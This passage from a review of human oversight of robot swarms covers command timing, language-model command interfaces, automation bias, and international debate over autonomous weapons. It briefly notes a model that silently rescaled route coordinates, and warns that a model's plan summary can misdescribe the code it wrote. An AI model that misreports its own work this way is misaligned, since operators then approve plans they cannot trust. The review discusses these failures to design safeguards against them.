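Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, tested whether people could find the best moment to give a command for themselves. Participants watched a swarm move from a random start towards one formation and chose when to send it to a second, which it had to reach as soon as possible. With practice, they learned to come close to the best time. They could do better with a display that showed the values the robots were converging on.

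Sycara explains that the unaided task is hard because people recognise a group by cues such as shared direction, similar speed and closeness, and a swarm that is changing formation provides few of them. Robots on their way to a circle may pass close to the positions they need for an S-shape without looking like an S. A display could plot how far the robots are from the S-shape, so that the operator would only have to notice when that distance stopped falling.

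Li, Nam and colleagues write in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people in such experiments almost always act too early. This may be sensible for someone who is unsure. In the worked example, the task takes at most 39 seconds in total if the person acts too early, but there is no limit on how long it can take if they act too late.

Li and colleagues also tested a planning aid. Twenty-one people directed ten simulated robots around obstacles by listing behaviours, such as flocking east or gathering, and how long each should last. Eleven of them had the aid, which let them enter just the durations and have software find the best behaviours. Each participant had four minutes for each of 12 maps.

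The aid did not significantly change the length of the robots' paths or the share of maps that people completed. (Li and colleagues give that share as about 75 percent in one sentence and about 25 percent in another, so one figure is probably the failure rate.) Participants who had the aid used it for only a quarter of their plans. It took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes sent the swarm to a spot near the goal but behind an obstacle. The people who used it most produced shorter paths, but they chose to use it, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

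This aid chose the behaviours and left the timing to the operator, although people tend to get the timing wrong. It seems more promising for the operator to choose the next behaviour and the software to decide when to start it, as Nagavalli and colleagues' algorithm could do. The software would need an accurate model of the swarm. If the robots in the worked example settled at a rate of 0.12 per second instead of 0.1, a command timed for 6.9 seconds would come about a second late, and the swarm would take 22 seconds to reach the goal. Software that watched the swarm and sent the command as the swarm passed the goal would avoid this mistake, but only if the position reports were up to date. With ten seconds of delay in each direction, the software would have to send the command before the swarm set off.

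## Commands given in ordinary language

An operator who calls a play, changes a parameter or steers a leader must first learn which commands the system accepts. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can translate ordinary sentences into commands the robots can execute. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator to take commands this way.

Designers use the language model in two ways. It can translate the operator's sentence into a choice from a fixed library, so the operator selects a behaviour without a menu, or it can write code for a new behaviour. The main risk with a fixed library is that the model picks the wrong behaviour. When the model writes new code, the behaviour itself may also be faulty.

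### Choosing from a fixed library

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, describe a voice interface that recognises only 13 actions, such as inspect, survey, suspend and abort. It can address one of five drones, one of three teams, or all the drones together. Suppose the operator wants the red team to inspect a warehouse:

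1. The operator says "Team red, inspect the warehouse". A speech recogniser writes this down, perhaps as "Team read, inspect the warehouse".
2. A small language model called Rnj1, running on a local computer, changes "read" to "red" because that is the name of a team. It then fills in a form with an action (inspect), an addressee (team red), details (the warehouse) and its confidence from 0 to 1, which it lowers by at least 0.1 because it had to correct a word.
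3. Conventional software checks whether the team can carry out the action in its present state. For example, it rejects an order to land if the drone isn't flying.
4. If confidence is high, the command goes ahead. If it is lower, the system asks the operator to confirm or repeat the command. Critical commands such as abort always need confirmation.
5. A conventional planner divides the job, and each drone in the team receives its own task.

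Ameri and colleagues tested how well the system interpreted commands, but not the final planning step. They used computer-generated speech in 11 accents, with no human operators. The system got both the action and the addressee right for 70.5 percent of commands in clear audio and 62.9 percent in noise. When it didn't correct misheard words, those figures fell to 50.6 and 42.5 percent. The test was fairly harsh, since they deliberately left the addressee out of some commands and some of the speech was hard even for people to understand.

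Most of the errors concerned who should act. In clear audio, the system identified the right action 91.5 percent of the time but the right addressee only 75.4 percent. Failures that Ameri and colleagues call catastrophic, such as an unintended abort or landing, occurred at a rate of 7.4 percent in clear audio and 15.3 percent in noise. A real operator would presumably stop some of these at the confirmation step.

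Instructions can still be ambiguous with a fixed library. The model confused "abort", which makes a drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. "Stop what you are doing" could mean either. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), the model misread only highly ambiguous instructions, so asking for clarification may be better than guessing.

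*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, September 2025) describes a system that gives the user the final choice. The user enters keywords such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the software offers four commands, including "Patrol the area" and "Move forward and patrol". The user picks one, chooses between text, voice and direct steering, and selects a robot. All the robots receive a message containing the chosen robot's name, the command and the method of control, but only the named robot acts on it.

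The demonstration used three TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots. The paper doesn't name the language model or state whether the robots were real or simulated. Each command goes to one robot, so sending all three on patrol takes three commands, and the operator's effort still grows in proportion to the number of robots, or O(n).

Eumi and colleagues tried various keywords but report no success rate. They score each command by how many words it shares with the user's keywords:

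base score = 0.6 + 0.4 × (number of shared words / number of different words in the two together)

A command with no words in common therefore still gets 0.6. In the published results, the user's own command "run right" scored 0.6, and the module that identifies the user's intent responded with "Patrol mode activated". The paper reports high user satisfaction, but the software assigned the satisfaction levels by formula. Eumi and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules for recognising intent may handle complex or ambiguous requests poorly, and that they have not yet run large user studies or compared SwarmChat with other interfaces.

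A library can also supply parts for the model to combine. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a model arranges permitted actions into a behaviour tree, which sets their order and what to do if one fails. For example, the user might ask simulated robots to wander until they detect a target, then approach it and turn red. A filter rejects unsafe requests before they reach the model, and a conventional program then rejects any tree that has a faulty structure or includes an action that isn't permitted.

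After extra training on 2,063 examples, a model called Falcon3-Instruct-10B produced an acceptable tree for 72 percent of 50 test instructions, or 98 percent when the prompt included two worked examples. Acceptable means only that the robots could run the tree. A tree that turned the robots red before they had found the target would pass, because each action in it is permitted. Majeed and Majid acknowledge that their checks don't prove that a tree is safe to run.

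### Writing a new behaviour on request

Auto-HSI, from September 2026, lets users invent both the behaviour and the gesture that starts it. In the system that Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-HSI*, describe, a user who wants the robots to form a long rectangle would go through these steps:

1. The user spreads both hands in front of a camera, closing the fists before and after to mark where the gesture begins and ends. The software stores the path of the palms.
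2. The user types or dictates a description, such as "stretch the formation into a long rectangle". The software sends this to a language model, along with the functions it may use and the behaviours the user has already created.
3. The model adds to a state machine, a program made up of states and rules for moving between them. It creates a state for stretching, links the gesture to it, and writes the code that runs when the robots enter the state, while they are in it and when they leave.
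4. The software checks that the code compiles. If it doesn't, the model has to correct it, without involving the user.
5. The user watches the behaviour in a simulator and describes any changes.
6. Every robot receives a copy of the finished state machine.

The model is then not used for control unless the user asks for another change. When the camera detects the gesture, the central computer broadcasts the gesture's name, and each simulated robot looks up the response in its own copy of the code.

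The model writes code freely, but the range of behaviours is limited because the code relies on existing functions that create, reshape, rotate and move formations. A user can ask for a new shape, but a new way of searching for survivors would need functions the prototype lacks.

Nazzari and colleagues tested the code-writing step by asking three models (DeepSeek v4 Pro, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Gemma 4 31B) to reproduce 15 behaviours that the researchers had programmed by hand. The robots' target positions were close enough to those in the hand-written version in 91.4 percent of 270 trials. All the trials involving basic movement or changes to an existing state machine succeeded. About three-quarters of the failures came from creating new shapes, the task that makes the most use of open-ended language. With less detailed descriptions, only 69 percent of new shapes were correct.

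The researchers then had three people control 50 simulated robots. Each person created their own interface and used it to push a ball into a goal, guide the robots through a maze with narrow gaps, and split them into two groups to push two balls at once. They did each task with and without random errors in the robots' wheel speeds, and completed all 18 trials. The errors made some tasks much harder. One person needed 26 gestures and 125 seconds to complete the two-ball task without errors, but 205 gestures and 720 seconds with errors.

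In a separate test, the system also recognised 94.4 percent of 656 gestures. It recognised 99 percent of simple one-handed swipes but missed about one in seven two-handed shapes.

Evidence from real robots is limited to two demonstrations, one with four robots and one with six. In both, a central computer ran the code and sent motor commands to the robots. Nazzari and colleagues call the reliance on this computer and on external motion tracking a major limitation. They add that their operators could see the whole swarm from above, and that real use would require an emergency mode and better feedback. According to a note about the data, the raw videos show the authors' faces, so some of the operators were probably developers. The trials therefore don't show how well an untrained person would do.

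Other systems give the model more freedom. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write programs for ten tasks, such as flocking, exploring and surrounding a moving target. The models turn the instruction into a list of constraints, then write and review the code. After a test in simulation, the software installs the code on every robot. With o1-mini, the programs succeeded in 81 percent of 1,000 simulated trials. Today's models would probably do better. Detailed instructions helped but didn't guarantee success. In a demonstration, writing the code took about six minutes, a long wait in an emergency.

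*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns one sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire, into routes for up to five simulated drones. In a prototype, one model silently rescaled the map coordinates, which shifted every route. The developers therefore restricted the model to choosing which places to inspect and gave route planning to a fixed program. With that change, the drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions.

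### Are words better than menus?

IMPACT's operators could call plays by voice but hardly ever did, though speech recognition was much worse then.

The newer studies mostly compare language with methods that take more work than a menu. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 volunteers plan missions for simulated robots. People without relevant expertise needed 48 seconds to plan with the system's help and 101 seconds without it. The system also used formal rules and automatic scheduling, so the time saved can't be attributed to language alone.

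In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a language interface with writing Python code by hand. Ten operators each directed three simulated drones in ten disaster scenarios. With the language interface, they succeeded in 94 percent of missions and took 463 seconds on average, compared with 87 percent and 1,295 seconds when they wrote the code. An operator with a good set of plays wouldn't have to write code either, so a language interface might save much less time when compared with plays.

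*Chat with UAV* (2025) compared a language interface with a conventional drone control station. Participants preferred the language interface, but they judged it from video clips without using it.

Studies outside robotics suggest that whether ordinary language helps depends on the task. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial decisions. People reported less mental effort with the chatbot, but their effort rose more steeply than with the dashboard as tasks got harder, and the chatbot saved time only on simpler tasks. In *Just Like This* (2026), people doing graphics tasks completed 47 percent of trials with speech alone and 69 percent when they could also point. Robot operators often need to specify places and shapes too, so the most useful interface may combine words with a map.

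There have been few field trials, but some have gone well. In *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (2025), three ground robots and a high-altitude drone succeeded in 87.5 percent of real-world missions given in ordinary language. This is good evidence that such commands can work outside a simulator, but not that they work better than a menu.

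### What a tested play has that new code lacks

A play in a library has usually been tested, and its entry in the shared task model gives the operator and the software a common description of what should happen. A behaviour that a language model has just written may have neither advantage. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) also warns that the same words can produce different swarm behaviour on different occasions, so an operator can't assume that an instruction that worked once will work again.

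New code can also remove a behavior that nobody thought to mention. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich, 2025) describes a swarm that automatically requests new code from a language model when it gets stuck. In simulation, some of the new code no longer checked whether other robots were stuck, so the swarm left some robots behind. An operator watching the group as a whole might have seen it start moving again and concluded that the new code worked.

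One remedy is to keep generated code once it has worked, as Auto-HSI does, so that the same gesture runs the same code each time. An operator who tests such a behaviour, names it and saves it has in effect added a play to the library. But its meaning may be clear only to the person who created it. In one Auto-HSI trial, a swipe to the right rotated the formation, while in another it squeezed the formation into a rectangle. A colleague taking over would have to learn the first operator's names and gestures, so a team would probably do better to agree on shared ones.

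### Testing the behaviour in simulation

A simulation can reveal code that crashes, robots that collide and formations that look wrong. In one Auto-HSI demonstration, run entirely in simulation, the operator stopped the robots and asked for two new gestures for reshaping their formation. Adding these took 62 seconds. The operator then saw that both gestures had the same effect and asked for a correction, which took another 25 seconds. It would be much safer to find such a mistake in a simulator before a real mission.

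Someone or something still has to recognise the mistake. In GenSwarm, a model that can interpret images reviews a video of the simulation, but this raised the success rate only from 71 to 74 percent across six tasks. Numerical tests can miss mistakes too. Ji, Chen and colleagues counted gathering as successful if every robot finished within one unit of its nearest neighbour. Robots that split into pairs far apart would pass that test without having gathered.

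A simulation also covers only the conditions its designers included. If it leaves out wind, weak batteries or lost messages, a behaviour can pass every test and still fail outdoors. The operator could run the code under many different conditions, but this takes time and may still miss a dangerous combination.

### Making every plan obey formal rules

Designers can state some requirements precisely enough for software to enforce them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. In their trial with real robots, rescuing casualties came before putting out fires. A simplified version of that rule is:

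(not f) U c

Here f means "a robot is fighting a fire", c means "all casualties are safe", and U means "until". The rule holds if all the casualties eventually become safe and no robot fights a fire before then. Software works out which task sequences satisfy all the rules, the language model fills in the steps for each task, and a scheduler assigns them to robots.

This check can rule out a forbidden sequence of actions before any robot moves, however convincing the model's plan looks. But it can only enforce rules that someone has written, and it depends on correct information about the world. If the drones overlook an injured person, the software will treat c as true and let the robots start on the fires. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge another gap, that their planner assumes robots can reliably carry out each step.

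Their results also show how much the operator still contributed. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, one operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds. When the researchers removed human verification, the plan-quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The trial with real robots succeeded, but it used three operators for eight robots.

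### Reading the plan back to the operator

If the system explains its plan before acting, the operator can catch mistakes that no programmed rule covers. For commands that affect many things at once, *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) recommends that the system state its interpretation of the request and the planned action, highlight that action on screen, and wait for confirmation.

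Ji, Hu and colleagues measured the effect of letting an operator review a plan before the system runs it. Their system shows the operator a short summary, the reasoning behind the plan and the code. Missions succeeded 62 percent of the time when the system ran its first plan without asking, and 94 percent when operators could reject or correct it. Half of the failures without a review were collisions with wind zones that appeared during the mission. Operators could help because they sometimes had information that the model lacked, such as a weather alert.

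The paper claims that confirmation eliminates the risk of errors introduced by the model, but 6 percent of missions still failed. Operators may approve a plan without reading it closely, and few will be able to check code under pressure, so most will rely on the summary. If the same model writes the code and the summary, the summary can describe what the operator asked for while the code does something else.

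A preview drawn from the commands the robots will receive is safer than a description of the model's plan. In Sautenkov and colleagues' prototype, a map of the original waypoints would have looked correct even though the model later shifted the routes. A map of the final routes could have revealed the error.

The read-back also needs enough detail to reveal a misunderstanding. A pilot who orders a reconnaissance and hears only "Reconnoitring the village" still won't know whether the drones will stay out of sight. If the pilot wanted them hidden, "Three drones will fly over the main street at 50 metres" would expose the misunderstanding. With a hundred drones, the system can't list every route in a sentence or two, so it has to choose which details to leave out.

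## What is lost when nobody watches each robot

A short description of what a hundred drones are about to do leaves out nearly everything about any one of them, as does a play, a parameter or a command to a leader. Commanding a team as a unit therefore saves effort but weakens individual-level oversight, the operator's ability to notice, understand and correct what a particular robot does. It also makes it harder to decide who should be held responsible for what that robot did.

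These abilities can fail separately. An operator may see that a drone has left its route without knowing why, or may know why but have no way to command that drone alone.

### How an average hides a stray robot

If one of 100 robots travelling together is 50 metres off course, the group's centre shifts by only 50/100 = 0.5 metres. In a swarm of 1,000, it would shift by 5 centimetres.

The group's spread reveals little more. Suppose the stray robot started at the centre, and the other 99 have a standard deviation of 20 metres in the direction it went. The standard deviation for the whole group rises from 19.9 metres to 20.5, so an ellipse on the operator's screen would grow about 3 percent. People searched an area and predicted a swarm's outline as well with such summary displays as with full ones. But those tasks depended on where the group was, so the results don't show that anyone could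 spot one faulty robot this way.

Software could report the largest error in the team instead of the average. This is still a single number for any size of team, and here it would be 50 metres. It is easy to calculate for a planned team, because the software can compare each robot's position with its route. A robot in a swarm has no assigned route, so the software can only compare it with its neighbours. The software may then flag a robot that is correctly going around a tree and miss a whole group heading the wrong way.

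Robots can also fail in ways that don't affect their position. A drone can be in the right place but have a dirty lens and report that an occupied room is empty.

Kolling and colleagues count robustness to the failure of individual robots among the main advantages of a swarm. When one robot fails, the others carry on and the group's results barely change. This is good for the mission, but it removes one sign that might have alerted the operator. Losing one searcher in a hundred may reduce the ground covered by about 1 percent. If that searcher is drifting down towards a motorway, it endangers drivers just as much however well the other 99 are doing.

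### Finding the cause and correcting one robot

In a planned team, the operator can look up a robot's task and route and see where it departed from them. It is harder to trace why a robot in a swarm turned, because each robot responds to neighbours that were responding to their own neighbours. If every robot has six neighbours and influence travels one link per update, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 chains of influence lead back three updates from a single turn.

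The robot that behaves oddly may not be the one with the fault. If one robot's compass is wrong and its neighbours average their headings with its own, they will turn too. An operator who removes the robot that turned furthest could easily remove a working one.

An operator who correctly diagnoses a problem still needs a way to act on it. CCAST's commander could select a single vehicle and stop it or send it elsewhere, but most swarm commands can't target one robot. Steering a stray robot by hand requires a separate link to it, and its neighbours may follow it as if it were a leader. Designers could prevent this by having the other robots ignore any robot under manual control, except to avoid hitting it.

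Stopping the whole swarm is the crude alternative. Stopping 100 robots for 20 seconds loses 2,000 seconds of robot time, or about 33 minutes of one robot's work. That loss is worth accepting to prevent a crash, but an operator who has to stop the swarm for every minor fault will probably start to ignore minor faults.

### Why oversight still grows with the team

Even when a team command takes constant effort, exceptions add work for every robot. The numbers below show how quickly that work can fill the operator's time. They are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a team command takes 20 seconds and the operator gives one every five minutes. Each robot also needs 20 seconds of individual help once an hour. With n robots, the busy share of the operator's time is:

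U = 20/300 + n × 20/3,600

The table also includes an estimate of the average time a job waits. Assuming that jobs arrive at random and the operator handles them in order, this is 20 × U / (2 × (1 − U)) seconds.

| Robots | Time on team commands | Time on individual robots | Total | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 1 second |
| 50 | 6.7% | 27.8% | 34% | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 6.7% | 55.6% | 62% | 16 seconds |
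| 150 | 6.7% | 83.3% | 90% | 90 seconds |
| 168 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 100% | Keeps growing |

The team command takes one-fifteenth of the operator's time, whatever the size of the team. The rest goes to helping individual robots, which limits the team to about 168. Faster team commands could raise that limit only to 180, but if each robot needed help once every ten hours instead of every hour, the limit would be 1,680. Making the robots more reliable would therefore help far more here than improving the command interface.

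Real exceptions also tend to arrive together, as they did in OFFSET when the weather or the network was bad. If a gust blows 20 drones off course at once, the operator needs 400 seconds to help them all, and the last one waits more than six minutes.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the operator learns of every exception without looking for it. Suppose the operator also glances at each robot for one second every five minutes. With 100 robots, this takes another 33 percent of the operator's time and brings the total to about 96 percent. Even then, a robot that strays just after a glance goes unseen for almost five minutes. In that time, a drone flying at 10 metres per second can travel nearly 3 kilometres.

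### Why spare time doesn't guarantee attention

In the example with 100 robots, a new job arrives every 32 seconds on average and takes 20 seconds, so the operator is busy 62 percent of the time. The other 38 percent, which could go to watching the robots, comes in gaps of about 12 seconds. People used to reliable automation tend not to spend such short gaps checking it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and the related problem of automation bias. Complacency, a failure to monitor automation closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The review found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

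Automation bias is relying too much on what an automated aid reports or recommends. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it, and that it affected teams as well as individuals. So adding a second operator reduces the workload but doesn't guarantee an independent check.

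The conditions for complacency closely match the job of commanding a large team. The operator's manual task is helping the robots that have requested help, and this draws attention away from watching the ones that seem fine. As the team grows, helping takes more time, which leaves less for watching even though there are more robots to watch.

More recent evidence comes mainly from accidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the 2016 crash that was the first fatal one in the US involving Tesla's Autopilot. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. US road-safety investigators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million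 cars to add more prominent alerts and further checks, but Kahn and colleagues report that it was unclear whether the changes worked.

A driver has only one machine to watch and is sitting in it. A remote operator with a hundred machines has less reason to stay alert to any one of them, so the problem could well be worse, though there is little direct evidence from large robot teams.

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and can't do. This recommendation is in tension with the earlier finding that training doesn't prevent automation bias. Training probably helps when the bias comes from false beliefs, such as the belief that a drone can recognise a child. It is less likely to help someone who knows the drone's limits but is busy with another drone.

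Too little trust also does harm. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, where people followed incorrect directions from the automation, with the Navy's AEGIS system, where a bias against the automation caused harm. An operator who overrules the software at every doubt could bring back the workload that team commands were meant to remove, and some of the overrides would be wrong.

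### Can one decision cover an armed swarm?

Who answers for a robot's actions matters most when the robot carries weapons. The laws of war put obligations on states and people, not on machines, according to a March 2026 Reuters story in ThePrint. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomes draft UN wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The coalition argues that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

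A rule that makes the operator responsible is therefore not enough. Suppose an operator sends 100 armed drones to attack vehicles in an area, and drone 62 destroys an ambulance. The operator can be held responsible for choosing the area and the time. But if nothing on the screen distinguished drone 62 from the other 99, the operator had no chance to prevent that strike. The commander who allowed the mission, or whoever tested the vehicle-recognition software, may be partly responsible.

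"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, and Barca still lists achieving it over swarms as a significant challenge. For commanding a team as a unit, the central question is how many uses of force one human judgement can cover.

On one view, a person can exercise enough judgement by approving a group's task, area and limits. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows for this view. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. The weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further instructions. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A swarm sent against a particular column of tanks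 might count as semi-autonomous, even if the drones chose which tanks to hit.

The framework is not settled, however. In July, when people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update.

The strongest case for group approval is defence against another swarm. In Defense One (2021), General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, accepted that a person might have to make the first decision but doubted that "any human can keep up with a drone swarm". Fifty drones flying at 100 kilometres per hour cover 5 kilometres in three minutes, but an operator would need almost 17 minutes to judge them all at 20 seconds each.

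The opposing view is that each use of force needs its own human judgement. Article 36 (2024), a British campaign organisation, comes close to this. It supports a definition of autonomous weapons based on the user not choosing, or even knowing, the specific target and the exact time or place of the strike. It also wants the definition to include weapons that need only nominal human input after activation, so that a quick click on "approve" would not count as control. If each of 100 strikes needs 30 seconds of real thought, the operator needs 50 minutes, and the effort is O(n) again. Supporters can reasonably reply that other concerns may outweigh the benefit of killing quickly.

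The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a position between these two. Its *Autonomous weapons* recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For weapons that target objects, it recommends limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement about "a specific attack". It also recommends effective supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon in time. An attack can include more than one strike, so this judgement would not always require a separate decision for each drone. The ban would rule out a swarm that hunts soldiers, however tightly the operator limited its area.

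How much changes between the decision and the strike seems a better test than the number of robots. A person who approves a three-minute defence against fifty similar drones approaching over open sea knows nearly everything relevant about every shot. But if fifty drones search a town for an hour, a bus may arrive in the fortieth minute that the person who approved the mission did not know about. Restricting the mission to ten minutes, one square kilometre and only tanks as targets would narrow this gap in knowledge, but the operator would still need a way to call off a strike.

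Swarms can also be hard to predict. In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A team following planned routes that the operator has seen could meet that standard. Meeting it would be much harder for a swarm like Couzin's, which can form either a ring or a flock at the same settings, depending on what it was doing before.

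### What the UN talks have settled

The UN talks have not settled how many strikes one judgement can cover. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The expert group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both sides could accept this phrase, because one can argue that a single approval for many strikes is appropriate in a fast defensive battle.

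Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the draft did not explicitly ban systems that inherently lack human control. It also objected to removing a requirement that the weapons' effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. That requirement would matter a great deal for swarms because designers would have to make each robot's actions traceable. By August, a newer draft contained a similar requirement for how the weapons operate, and the ICRC (2026) linked this requirement to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

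On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It instead told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether that instrument will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

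Both camps hold that existing law applies. The ICRC (2025) holds that this law already prohibits some autonomous weapons altogether, but it wants new rules to make the limits clear to the people who build and use them. Until states agree on such rules, each military will largely decide for itself how much one approval can cover.

### Validating plans and intervening sparingly

Outside weapons control, some designers aim for a middle course in which the operator checks the plan but seldom controls individual robots. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, describe such a system for disaster relief and similar work. They argue that no general measure reliably predicts whether a plan will stay sound once robots begin to carry it out, so a person needs to validate it and be able to step in.

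The operator can ask to add a mission, cancel one, change its deadline or priority, or move particular robots to another mission. The software divides the robots into teams, and each team's leader passes orders down and combined reports up. The screen shows a map, the order of the tasks, and a timeline for each team and each robot, so the operator can inspect one robot without following all of them.

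In the main simulation, 80 robots completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 smaller jobs, in 180.4 seconds. The software revised the plan 12 times, taking at most 0.87 seconds each time. At one point, the operator raised the priority of one task and assigned ten robots to another, which left too few robots of the right type for the first. The software reported the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests, and the operator chose the urgent task. This is a good use of a person, because the software could find the conflict but couldn't determine which task mattered more.

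The operator still made at least eight requests in three minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, according to Wang and colleagues' account of the run. Four of them came within ten seconds. Two moved a single robot each, so even this operator sometimes directed robots individually. The run was partly a demonstration of the features, and a real mission might need fewer requests.

The software also handled robot failures in larger simulations. With 170 robots and 100 tasks, it completed every task by bringing in other robots, taking 923 seconds when the probability of failure was 5 percent and 1,120 seconds when it was 10 percent. Each failure the software can repair leaves the operator one fewer exception to handle, which is encouraging for the workload calculation above. But a robot that keeps going and wrongly reports success is harder to deal with than one that drops out, because the software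 has no reason to replace it.

Wang and colleagues measured completion, response times and planning times. They did not report the operator's workload or how many faulty plans a person caught, so the results support the planner more than the human check. In the best example of the check, from a smaller simulation with 12 drones, the operator realised that a routine delivery was obstructing an urgent rescue and cancelled the delivery.

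When HECTOR revises its plan, teams finish the tasks they have already started. Wang and colleagues chose this for safety and continuity, and it makes sense for a drone halfway through a delivery. It would need to change for riskier work, because the operator needs a stop command that works immediately if a drone is doing something harmful.

### Making alerts worth reading

An alert tells the operator which robot needs attention, so nobody has to watch all of them. But large teams produce many false alarms. Suppose software checks each of 100 robots once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. The operator then gets six false alarms an hour. If a robot in the team seriously strays once every ten hours, there are 60 false alarms for each real one, and the operator could naturally start dismissing alarms.

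A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses smaller errors. It would be better for the software to check a suspected error before interrupting anyone, for example by having a neighbouring robot measure the first robot's position. Grouping related alerts would also help. If the same gust blows twenty drones off course, the software should send one message about wind that lists the drones.

Alerts also cover only the faults that someone thought to define. An operator who relies on them may assume that all is well when no alert appears, which is how errors of omission happen.

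### Inspecting robots at random

The operator can look for undefined faults by inspecting individual robots, but this is a poor way to catch a particular fault. If one robot in 100 has strayed, an operator who inspects ten different robots at random has a 10 percent chance of checking it.

Random inspection is much better for estimating how often things go wrong. If at least 5 percent of cases had faults, 59 independent random checks would all come up clean less than 5 percent of the time. So 59 clean checks are fairly strong evidence that the fault rate is below 5 percent, as long as the inspector would recognise a fault. Software should choose the robots, because people tend to look at the ones already doing something interesting. Inspectors could also do the checks after a mission, when nobody is busy with exceptions.

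### Limits that each robot enforces

Designers can build limits into a play, such as a boundary, a maximum duration or a minimum height over roads. Once the operator has set these limits, each robot can enforce them on itself, so the operator's effort stays constant as the team grows. The other remedies don't achieve this to the same degree.

The fault that makes a robot go wrong can also defeat the limit meant to contain it. If a drone's navigation is wrong by 50 metres, it can cross a boundary while still calculating that it is inside. The boundary therefore needs a margin larger than the likely error, or the drone needs a second source of position that doesn't share the fault.

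### Separate approval for grave acts

The system can require a person to approve each action that cannot be undone, such as firing a weapon. The operator's work then grows with the number of such actions, which may be far smaller than the number of robots. If 100 drones search an area and five find something that requires such a decision, the operator has five decisions to make.

When the operator falls behind, robots that need approval wait, while robots that act unless the operator objects go ahead without review. With Cummings and Mitchell's most automated drones, the operator had 30 seconds to veto an attack. If ten such attacks were pending at once, the operator would have three seconds for each. A veto that works for four drones can therefore become meaningless with a hundred.

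Waiting for approval is safer where delay harms nobody, but it doesn't remove automation bias. An operator who has approved 40 correct requests in a row may hardly look at the next. Showing the camera image before the software's recommendation might help, because the operator would have to form a view first. Designers could also test operators with occasional false requests, as long as approving one could never release a weapon.

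### Records for later review

A record can help people find out why a robot acted harmfully and who should answer for it, though it cannot prevent the act. For a planned team, the record should include the operator's command, the limits, the plan the software produced and any changes to it. In a swarm, a robot's own log may show only that it turned to match its neighbours, so investigators would also need the neighbours' positions and headings at that moment, recorded on a common clock.

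The amount of data grows with the team. If 100 robots each log ten entries a second, an hour-long mission produces 3.6 million entries. Nobody can read that many, so investigators will depend on software to pick out the relevant ones. If a robot is lost, its log may be lost too, which is a reason to have neighbouring robots keep a copy of the last few minutes of it.

People may also trust a record too much. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran UK post offices. People using the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that the output was wrong. A swarm's log could similarly lead investigators to blame an operator for a command that arrived late or never arrived. Investigators therefore need evidence from a source other than the software that produced the log, such as the robots' original video or a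 separate recording of the operator's screen.
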